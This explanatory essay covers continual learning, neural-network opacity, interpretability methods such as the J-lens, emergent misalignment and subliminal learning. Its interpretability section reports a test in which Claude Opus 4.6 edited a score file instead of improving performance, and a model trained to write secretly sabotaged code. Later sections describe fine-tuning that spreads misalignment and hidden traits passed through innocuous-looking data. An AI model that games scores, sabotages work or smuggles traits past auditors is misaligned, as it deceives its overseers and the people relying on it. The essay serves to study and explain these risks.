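Forgetting makes a network less predictable, because a test result from January may no longer hold in March. Replay helps, but it protects only the behaviour that the replayed examples exercise. If a chatbot generates its own replay text, that text may never include a rare and dangerous request that the chatbot currently refuses, so the refusal could disappear without affecting any of the replayed examples. Fine-tuning can also cause unintended changes in behaviour.

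### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also keep its old skills but become worse at learning new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with five billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese remained new to the main model.

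The models came in eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model became slower at learning it. The two smallest began to slow after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights began only after the seventh. The effect was fairly small, and differences between the languages often obscured it.

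In a fitted formula, the number of training tokens before the decline starts is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This extrapolates from much smaller models, but it roughly matches an earlier finding that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

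Sudden switches between languages cannot be the whole cause, because three of the smaller models also declined when trained on a steady mixture of all eight. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that weights inside the networks tended to grow and some units became nearly inactive, but neither change consistently tracked the decline.

Letting a system learn could eventually leave it less adaptable as well as less predictable. A neural network's ability to adapt may decline with use, and nobody yet knows exactly why, whereas *a* in the running average stays at 0.1 unless somebody changes it. If the tower's owner finds that her lifts adjust to a new tenant within a week, she cannot assume that they will still do so after five years of learning.

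### Does a fixed system stay predictable?

No system with as many possible inputs as a language model can be fully tested, and the tests people can run may stop being relevant. The argument for a trade-off, however, compares learning systems with a fixed system that its makers have fully tested. Behdin and colleagues make the possibility that tests lose relevance central to their case for continual learning. They argue that a system should keep learning after release if no fixed version can be best and it still receives a reliable reward signal, a situation they call "measurable deployment". They exempt cases such as draughts, where a program has already solved the game and has nothing more to learn.

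They describe four ways in which the world can come to differ from what a system was trained on. The system may change its own surroundings, as when Lyft's program assigns a driver to a trip and leaves fewer drivers nearby for the next passenger. Surroundings also change on their own through wear, seasons and new laws. The people in charge may change what they want. And some situations are new because the world is too complicated for any training period to cover.

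Behdin and colleagues illustrate the effect of wear with a simulated rod that hangs from a hinge. A program must push the rod upright and keep it there while friction in the hinge grows, as if it were rusting. They compared a program that kept learning for 250,000 steps with frozen copies of it taken every 30,000 steps. The later copies did as well as the learning program when friction stayed constant, but the copies got worse as friction grew because they had never learned the stronger pushes that a stiffer hinge requires. The learning program stayed close to its best performance despite the added friction.

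A frozen copy always responded the same way to the same rod position, so its pushes were easier to predict than the learner's. But an observer could have predicted more confidently whether the learner's rod would still be upright later. Adaptation can therefore make a system's results easier to predict even when it makes its actions harder to predict. However, the experiment was favourable to learning, because the friction increased gradually and made old pushes inadequate, while the reward remained a correct measure of success throughout.

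Behdin and colleagues conclude that fixed systems are not a viable safer alternative, because they either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, which has its own risks. Their evidence from real products is mostly about performance. For example, Cursor's code-completion model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, but these figures don't measure whether anyone could predict its mistakes better than before.

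### The best reply for fixed systems

The best defence of fixed systems in a changing world is that change is easier to deal with if the system stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) emphasises that, with frozen weights, the model that evaluators test is the one people use. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) similarly warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single unchanging base model.

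The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware when released. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant's weights change towards whatever satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. Deliberate attacks would make this worse, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that malicious users could easily teach such a model to be racist. Repeating the safety tests might not solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests how to pass them.

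This example also shows a weakness in the case for learning. User approval is the kind of plentiful feedback that makes continual learning attractive, but it is a poor measure of whether a refusal was right. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to rewards that can be trusted, a condition that is much easier to meet when controlling a rod on a hinge than when training a chatbot.

Failures are also easier to investigate in a fixed system. If a frozen lift controller starts performing badly in March, an engineer can run January's and March's calls through the same weights and see which new traffic causes the problem. With a controller that learns, both the traffic and the weights have changed, and the engineer can separate their effects only if someone saved the earlier weights.

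Developers can still retrain a frozen model when conditions change, and test the new version before anyone relies on it. Behdin and colleagues dislike this arrangement because the system can improve only when and how people know to improve it. But the arrangement helps predictability because it gives people a chance to reject an update. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend keeping fallback policies ready in case a learner behaves unexpectedly.

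The driving experiments show why it is useful to be able to reject updates. The planner that fell to 0.318 had passed 48 of 56 test scenarios before its updates. Afterward it failed 28 of those 48 and passed only 2 that it had failed before. With replay, it failed only 1 scenario that it had passed before and still gained 2. Across the 24 main runs, Li and colleagues found no update method that measurably improved on the original planner in simulated driving.

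The results also depended on the choice of test. A simpler test compared the planned path with recorded driving, without letting the car's choices affect what happened next. For the other planner, the final version scored higher than the original on this test in 6 of 12 runs, although it drove worse in all 12. A developer who relied on this test could have released a worse planner half the time. The experiments rearranged existing recordings and did not follow roads as they changed over the years, so they cannot show how badly a planner would do if nobody ever updated it.

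How much predictability the tower's owner must give up therefore depends on how quickly her building changes compared with how quickly she can test. If a major tenant moves in once a year and a thorough test takes a week, she can install a new frozen version each time and lose little adaptability. If passengers' needs change from hour to hour, any frozen version may be out of date before testing ends. She would then be safest with a learner as simple as the running average, because its makers can prove its limits, and would have less reason to trust a large network that rewrites itself.

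## What developers cannot see when a neural network learns

Anyone deciding whether to trust a learning system would like to see what it has learned. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a case in which a court might need to. A bank uses a machine-learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the program never receives anyone's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. In a test of ten applicants whom a human panel considers equally qualified, the program accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

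Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, the program does this if it is a complicated neural network. A decision tree would be easier to audit. It is a branching list of questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than a certain amount, and each answer leads to another question or a decision. An auditor who read the questions might discover that the tree uses the addresses of people who were born in or once lived in mostly poor areas.

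An applicant's old address can stand in for race whenever the two are correlated. Suppose that 60% of black applicants and 10% of white applicants once lived in certain areas, and that a program rejects everyone who lived there and 20% of everyone else. It then rejects 68% of black applicants and 28% of white applicants.

"Nearly impossible" may slightly overstate how hard the network is to audit. An auditor could resubmit a rejected application with a different address and see whether the answer changes, but would first have to think of testing the address. If the form has 200 items, there are also 19,900 pairs of items that might matter only in combination. An auditor of the decision tree could avoid this search by reading the tree.

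### Secrecy, training, scale and opacity

The bank might refuse to hand over its program, but a court could order it to. If the applicant's lawyer couldn't read the code, she could hire somebody who can. If the program were a decision tree with a million branches, no expert could read it all, but a short search program could list every branch that mentions an address.

None of this would be enough to understand the network. The bank can provide every weight, and an expert can explain exactly how the arithmetic works. A search will find the weights applied to the address, but the next layer combines the address with everything else on the form, producing totals that don't match anything a loan officer would recognise. Unlike the million-branch tree, which is just too long to read, the network is opaque even to an expert with full access and plenty of time.

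In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity, which come from secrecy, lack of technical training, and the way learning programs work. She argued that the third goes beyond the amount of code. The distinction is useful because a law that forces companies to disclose their models only deals with secrecy.

Even a neural network's developers may be unable to see what it contains, such as a rule about addresses, or to predict how further training will change it. Researchers have made more progress on finding out what a network already contains.

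### Why single units rarely stand for single ideas

It is hard for developers to understand a network by finding out what each unit responds to. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that each unit in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most units seem to perform many distinct functions. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept its own pattern across many units.

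A layer with two units could represent three ideas, such as dogs, cars and taxes. The readings could be (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for taxes, which form three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. To check for an idea, a later unit multiplies each reading by the corresponding number in that idea's pattern and adds the results. When the text is about dogs, this gives 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the others, and the activation function turns the negative scores into zeros. The layer can therefore tell three ideas apart with two units, but neither unit stands for a single idea. The first unit, for example, goes up for dogs and down for both cars and taxes.

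If the text is about both dogs and cars, the readings add up to (0.5, 0.87), so dogs and cars each score 0.5 and taxes still score 0. If all three come up, the patterns cancel and every score is 0. The scheme works as long as few ideas are present at once, and most things a text could mention are missing from any given sentence.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover these patterns. It converts a layer's readings into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the readings from that list. Training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many non-zero entries, so the autoencoder learns to describe each set of readings with a few non-zero entries. Given enough examples from the two-unit layer, an autoencoder with three entries could find the three arrows.

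The autoencoder does not label its entries. Someone has to work out what each one means, typically from the passages that activate it most strongly, or have another model describe it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, lists this extra step and the expense of training among the method's drawbacks.

Circuit tracing uses the recovered entries to work out how a network reached a particular output. For a single prompt, researchers estimate how strongly each entry influenced later entries and the output, then draw these influences as a diagram called an attribution graph. For the mortgage network, a graph might show that an entry for poor neighbourhoods raised an entry for likely default, which lowered the applicant's score. That would be useful evidence in the lawsuit, but it would explain only one rejection, and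 researchers would need another graph for the next applicant.

### Reading words inside Claude

The July 2026 paper introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that needs less computation. At each layer of a language model, the researchers calculated how a small change in the readings would affect the model's tendency to produce each word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get one pattern for each word in the model's vocabulary. Comparing the model's readings on a new prompt with these patterns gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say.

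When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8. At intermediate layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced only the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Swaps like this changed the answer as intended in 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

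The spider pattern might have partly encoded the answer "8", in which case the swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate word had to be made earlier in the network, by about 17% on the paper's measure of depth, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed the number of legs.

The lens can also reveal misbehaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". Training had led another model to write subtly sabotaged code. The lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of that model's responses to ordinary coding requests, even when the code looked unremarkable. It showed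 no such words for an unmodified model.

Most of what happens inside the models remains unread. The lens patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's readings, and the rest includes information the model uses. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was working on a Spanish passage, its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right length although the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when a question required the model to use the length explicitly.

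The lens has other gaps. It can name only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network, and some later ones make no sense either. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. The researchers do not claim that the lens is enough to catch a misaligned model, because behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass these patterns, as the line breaks did. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, although *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model.

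### Is behaviour the only evidence?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the information in a neural network "can only be deduced from" its behaviour. The claim is part of an argument about blame for a learning machine's mistakes. He contrasted networks with expert systems, whose written rules people can inspect and correct, and called networks black boxes because of the principles of their architecture. In his view, people can test a network and observe its output, but they cannot look at the information stored in it or, more importantly, see what information is missing.

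The spider experiment is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can look at the stored information. The researchers found an intermediate step in the network's internals and changed the answer by editing it. Matthias could object that the J-lens is still based on behaviour, since each pattern gets its meaning from its effect on the words a model produces. But the researchers used behaviour only to calibrate the lens. When they applied it to the spider question, it showed a word that the model did not output. Someone who saw only the answer "8" could not have known whether the model had taken the intermediate step or memorised the whole sentence.

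Matthias's point about missing information has held up much better. If a similar lens for the mortgage network showed income, savings and age but nothing about race or neighbourhood, the bank could not conclude that the network used neither, because the lens might miss most of the network's activity. OpenAI reports that large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in small models it trained to be readable. An applicant who finds a neighbourhood rule inside the network may be able to prove discrimination, but the bank cannot yet rule out discrimination just because it found no such rule.

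### Emergent misalignment

Even if the bank could read today's network completely, it would not necessarily know what next month's fine-tuning will do. For example, in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that this could make a model broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, which had nothing to do with programming.

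Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as a failure in which narrow training causes bad behaviour across many kinds of prompts. This differs from the already known problem that fine-tuning could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The insecure code alone was not enough to cause emergent misalignment, which did not appear in a control experiment where Betley and colleagues had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

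Later experiments used simpler training material, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

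Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls it robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights, and tended to be more severe in larger models.

Differences in measurement may account for some of the disagreement. Another model usually grades the answers, and changing the grader or the threshold can substantially change the misalignment rate for the same text. A model that has become less capable may also give harmful answers by mistake. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, along with capability, coherence and refusals. It pairs each harmful training set with a matched benign one to separate the effects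 of harmful content from those of fine-tuning in general.

Nobody has settled why such narrow training spreads so widely, but there are clues inside the networks. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which trains only a small add-on set of weights. The addition's rank determines its size. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank-8 addition contains 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million, and a rank-1 addition only 2,000. A single rank-1 addition can produce emergent misalignment, even though it can shift a layer's readings along only one line. This is easier to explain if one general change affects the model's behavior in finance, politics and personal advice than if the model had to learn separate bad habits for each.

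In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of a general change. Fine-tuning shifted the models' internal readings in fairly similar ways on the narrow training prompts and the broader evaluation prompts. The Llama experiment suggests the change leaves some of the original model's structure intact. When researchers added the original model's pattern for honesty to the misaligned model's readings, misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20% and 25%, and honesty rose above the original model's score.

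Someone who read the risky financial advice before training would expect the model to give more of it, and might well worry about other harm. But they could not tell from the advice how far the harm would spread or which models it would affect. The insecure code is even harder to judge, because the same kind of code was harmful or harmless depending on the reason given for the request.

The models' internals might have helped with part of the forecast. Zhang and colleagues used the models' internal readings on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned the answers would be afterward. However, such a predictor has to be trained on scores from an already fine-tuned model. The result is therefore better evidence that developers can foresee which answers will go wrong than that they can foresee whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all.

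For now, testing during training is more practical. The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* usually mastered their task before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of their task performance. But a developer would know to stop only if the tests covered behavior outside the task, and a bank improving a model that gives mortgage advice may not think to ask it about politics.

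### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, the training data at least contains something bad. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a "teacher" model receives a hidden instruction to love cats, then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. A filter keeps only replies made up entirely of numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of these replies, without the instruction about cats. They then ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is. Its answer is sometimes cats, and the wording may be enthusiastic.

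The lift program with one weight, *w*, shows how this is possible. Suppose it also has a spare output that is twice its estimate of the travel time. Two copies, a teacher and a student, start with *w* = 1. The teacher trains on real lift trips until its weight reaches 3. The student trains only to match the teacher's spare output on random numbers, without any trip data. For an input of 5, the teacher's spare output is 30 and the student's is 10, so training raises the student's weight until it also reaches 3 and the student can estimate travel times.

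If the student's spare output had multiplied the estimate by 6, it would have matched the teacher's from the start, because 5 × 1 × 6 is also 30. The student would have kept its weight of 1 and learned nothing about lifts. The teacher's skill passes to the student only because the two copies start with the same internal arrangement.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a similar demonstration by Cloud and colleagues, using networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher trains on images of digits but also has extra outputs that this training doesn't use. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and learns only to copy the extra outputs on random noise, without seeing a digit or a label. In a reproduction by *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), students recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with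 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%, so even someone who knew the method could not have predicted a particular student's score very well.

A mathematical proof supports the effect, but it covers less than these experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the proof guarantees the student's first small update points partly in the direction the teacher moved from their shared starting weights, provided that the outputs reveal that movement. The proof doesn't guarantee this for later updates.

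Skills can also pass between language models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then answered unrelated instructions. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers counted letters better than a control trained on the original model's answers, but far worse than the teacher. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control (9.3%) and its own score before training (9.8%). Altering the data can also stop the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in the replies, or paraphrasing text, destroys the signal.

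Later work has narrowed the conditions further. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), three open models picked up no extra preference from a teacher when researchers fine-tuned all their weights instead of using LoRA. Nief and colleagues got the same result with full fine-tuning, and found only weak transfer when the LoRA rank was very low or very high. They conclude that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA. That may be true of animal preferences in open models, but the digit networks don't use LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tuned the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably.

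One proposed explanation is that the instruction to love cats acts roughly like a fixed pattern added to the teacher's internal readings, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher generates. The student learns a similar pattern because this helps it reproduce those numbers, and the pattern also makes the student talk about cats.

### Could inspecting the data have revealed the trait?

Someone reading the filtered replies would see only three-digit numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes research showing that most of the effect depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. An auditor could look for such positions, but would need some idea of which traits to compare. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) traced the signal to the geometry of the part of the network that converts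 internal readings into word scores, so a search for words related to the trait could miss it.

Software can sometimes detect traits in training data that a human reader would miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites one group that recovered a teacher's trait from its data by searching for a prompt that would account for the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that, even before the student had trained, the updates calculated from the cat-loving teacher's numbers pointed slightly more towards the cat pattern than those from ordinary numbers did. The researchers knew which pattern to look for, but a developer with a file of numbers from an unknown source would not. Even a developer who knew the teacher's trait might not be able to predict what the student would learn. In tests with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*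 (2026) found that a student could pick up a preference for a related colour more strongly than for the teacher's own.

A developer could instead fine-tune a copy and test it before release, but the test has to resemble the training. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and varied the opening line that stated which assistant the student was. They measured how often students with rank-8 additions mentioned wolves. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of responses did.

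| Opening line in training | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no line |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 97.9% | 0.9% | 13.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | 18.8% | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| None | 18.0% | 1.6% | 19.9% |

A tester who addressed the first student as Qwen would have concluded that it had become less interested in wolves, but when it was addressed as ChatGPT, almost all its answers mentioned them. Developers who cannot tell what a set of numbers will teach are better off using numbers generated by a model with a different base, or shuffling them if their order doesn't matter. Both precautions worked in these experiments, and neither required knowing which trait was hidden.

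## Whether an interpretable network must be a weaker one

The bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example could replace its neural network with a decision tree that an auditor can read. It may hesitate because it expects the tree to predict loan repayment less accurately. Many researchers share this expectation, and some treat it as a general law that making a model understandable makes it less accurate. Whether they are right depends partly on what it means to understand a model.

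### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that researchers use "interpretable" for several different properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if somebody can say what each input, weight and calculation means. A training method is algorithmically transparent if people understand it well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution even for data they have not seen.

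The lift program with one weight has all three properties, while the Amsterdam lift controller, with 210,000 weights, has none. Anyone can predict the one-weight program's output by multiplying the number of floors by three seconds, the weight has an obvious meaning, and training provably settles on the best value if the steps are small enough.

A large decision tree can be decomposable without being simulatable. Suppose the bank's tree asks every applicant 20 yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to a different next question. The tree contains 1,048,575 questions. Each one is in plain language, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. Working out a single decision still takes only 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might have two versions, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a prediction. A rejected applicant needs to follow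 only a short path through the tree, while an auditor looking for discrimination has to examine all of it.

Lipton concluded that decision trees, rule lists and linear models are not automatically interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree. Researchers who want a simulatable tree have to keep it small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) did so by limiting the depth of its trees. A tree with at most four questions on any path has at most 15 in total.

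Even a decomposable model can mislead people about what its parts mean. In Lipton's example, a linear model predicts who will catch flu. Its weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If it leaves them out, vaccination could appear linked to more flu, because the people most at risk may also be the most likely to get vaccinated.

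How much accuracy an interpretable network might lose depends on what "interpretable" means. A decomposable model can be any size, but a simulatable one has to be small, so it cannot hold the vocabulary of a language, let alone the facts that people expect a chatbot to know.

### Rudin's case for simple models

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published a chart showing accuracy falling smoothly as models became easier to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict.

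Rudin wants developers to make models inherently interpretable, through their design or training, instead of adding explanations afterwards. An added explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first model's outputs. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten. Even perfect agreement would not be enough to make the explanation faithful, because a faithful explanation has to describe the computation the first model performed.

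Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. An imitation can predict a tool's outputs well using inputs the tool never receives.

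Rudin expects accurate simple models to exist because limited data can leave many models roughly tied for best. Suppose a bank tests its models on 1,000 past applications. A model that is right 90% of the time could easily score anywhere between 88% and 92% by chance, so the bank cannot reliably distinguish models whose true accuracies differ by a point. Rudin calls the roughly tied models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. If the set is large and varied, she argues, it probably includes at least one model that people can understand.

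"Probably" matters here because the argument doesn't prove that any particular problem has a simple solution. Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, since very different learning methods often score about the same on the same data. She makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and late payments.

One of her demonstrations is a model with three rules. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

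The comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published it. The three rules therefore show that a long questionnaire added little, but a complicated learned model might still add more. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. Its organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, the black boxes performed no better than interpretable models, and an interpretable model that she had helped to build won a prize.

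Simple models also have practical advantages that may not show up in test scores. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing an error, compared with 3% for a form with three. People can also use what they learn from reading a model to improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the records and processing the data again.

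### When restricting the choice costs accuracy

The usual formal argument is that requiring interpretability can only remove options. A large enough neural network can imitate any short list of rules, so the best available network must be at least as accurate as the best available list. This is correct, but *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) explains why it doesn't settle whether an interpretable network must be weaker. The paper leaves interpretability undefined and assumes only that someone has marked some of the possible models as interpretable, without looking at the training data, and that the learner must choose from those.

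The error of a trained model then has two parts:

error = error of the best model in the permitted set + extra error from failing to find that model

A learned model's error on new data has two parts. The first is the error of the best model in the set the learner chooses from, and the second is the extra error from choosing with a limited sample. Restricting the set to interpretable models can raise the first part and never lowers it. It may reduce the second, because some models fit the sample by luck, and the learner is less likely to pick one of these when it has fewer models to choose from.

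Suppose the best possible network would misjudge 8% of mortgage applicants and the best short list of rules 10%. With 500 past applications to learn from, suppose the extra error is 5 points for the network and 1 point for the rules. Standard bounds on the extra error shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves them. If the actual errors shrink at that rate, the totals are:

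| Past applications | Network's error | Rule list's error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% + 5% = 13% | 10% + 1% = 11% |
| 2,000 | 8% + 2.5% = 10.5% | 10% + 0.5% = 10.5% |
| 50,000 | 8% + 0.5% = 8.5% | 10% + 0.1% = 10.1% |

A small bank would get better predictions from the rules, and a large bank from the network. The bounds depend on the VC dimension of a set of models, which measures how flexible the set is. It is the largest number of examples that models in the set could label in every possible way. If a set can match any labels on 500 examples, a perfect fit to them is no evidence that the model has learned anything. The bounds cover the worst case, so a real network's extra error may be much lower than they allow.

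Dziugaite and colleagues don't really contradict Rudin, although people sometimes present them as opposed. Their analysis allows interpretability to reduce accuracy, make no difference or improve it. In terms of the example, Rudin argues that the gap between 8% and 10% would be close to zero for many tables of meaningful data. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The mathematics can't establish how often that happens. It also holds the data fixed, so it leaves out the improvements that Rudin's team made to the grid records.

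A simple and accurate model may also exist that no one can find. Suppose the true rule for repayment is that an applicant has a high income and a steady job, or high savings and low debt, or a guarantor and a long tenancy. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method can always find a rule of this form, three alternatives joined by "or", unless a widely doubted conjecture about computing is true. But the same rule can be rewritten as eight conditions that must all hold, such as "high income or high savings or a guarantor", with one condition for each way of picking one item from each alternative. An efficient method can learn rules in this second form. With ten items in each alternative, though, there would be 1,000 conditions, and a reader could no longer see the simple rule in them.

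Rudin accepts that the search is hard. The program that produced her three rules looks for the list with the lowest total of two things, the share of past cases it gets wrong and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule must correct at least 1% of the cases to be included. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

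The mortgage lender can therefore train both kinds of model and compare them. Rudin proposes that organisations that introduce black boxes should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Her argument is much weaker for language. Training text is plentiful, so restricting the set of models gains little by reducing the chance that one fits the data by luck, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can produce good prose. A readable language model would have to be decomposable, and somebody would have to train one to find out how much performance that sacrifices.

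### A language model with most of its weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models to write Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. A weight of zero is the same as no connection, so each unit was connected to only a few others. This makes it harder for a network to spread one idea across many units, as happened in the two-unit layer that represented dogs, cars and taxes.

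The models train as usual, except that after every step the program keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each grid and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a grid has the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02 and the program keeps two, the grid becomes 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. If the next step raises the second weight to 0.5, the program keeps it and sets the 0.4 to zero. A connection that was removed can therefore return if its weight grows large enough. The program keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer, usually reaching the final limit halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is not zero.

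Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits, small sets of connected parts that together carry out one task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every part of the network an on/off switch. Switching a part off freezes its output at its average over the training text. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, not the weights, and penalizes both errors on the task and each part left on. Training follows slopes, and an on/off switch has none, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. This process, called pruning, is meant to find the smallest circuit that reaches a set standard, equivalent to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer.

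### How the model closes a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit Gao and colleagues describe for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

The models are transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. Besides ordinary units, a transformer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head scores each earlier token by multiplying a "query" number from the current token by a "key" number from the earlier one, then copies a "value" mainly from the tokens with the highest scores. The circuit works like this:

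1. When the model reads the opening mark, one unit becomes positive for either kind of mark. It detects that there is a quotation mark.
2. Another unit becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the point where the string should end, an attention head uses the detecting unit as its key, so it copies almost entirely from the opening mark.
4. The value it copies comes from the unit that distinguishes the two kinds, and this raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

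The units and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues hope that having so few connections could eventually let someone trace such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

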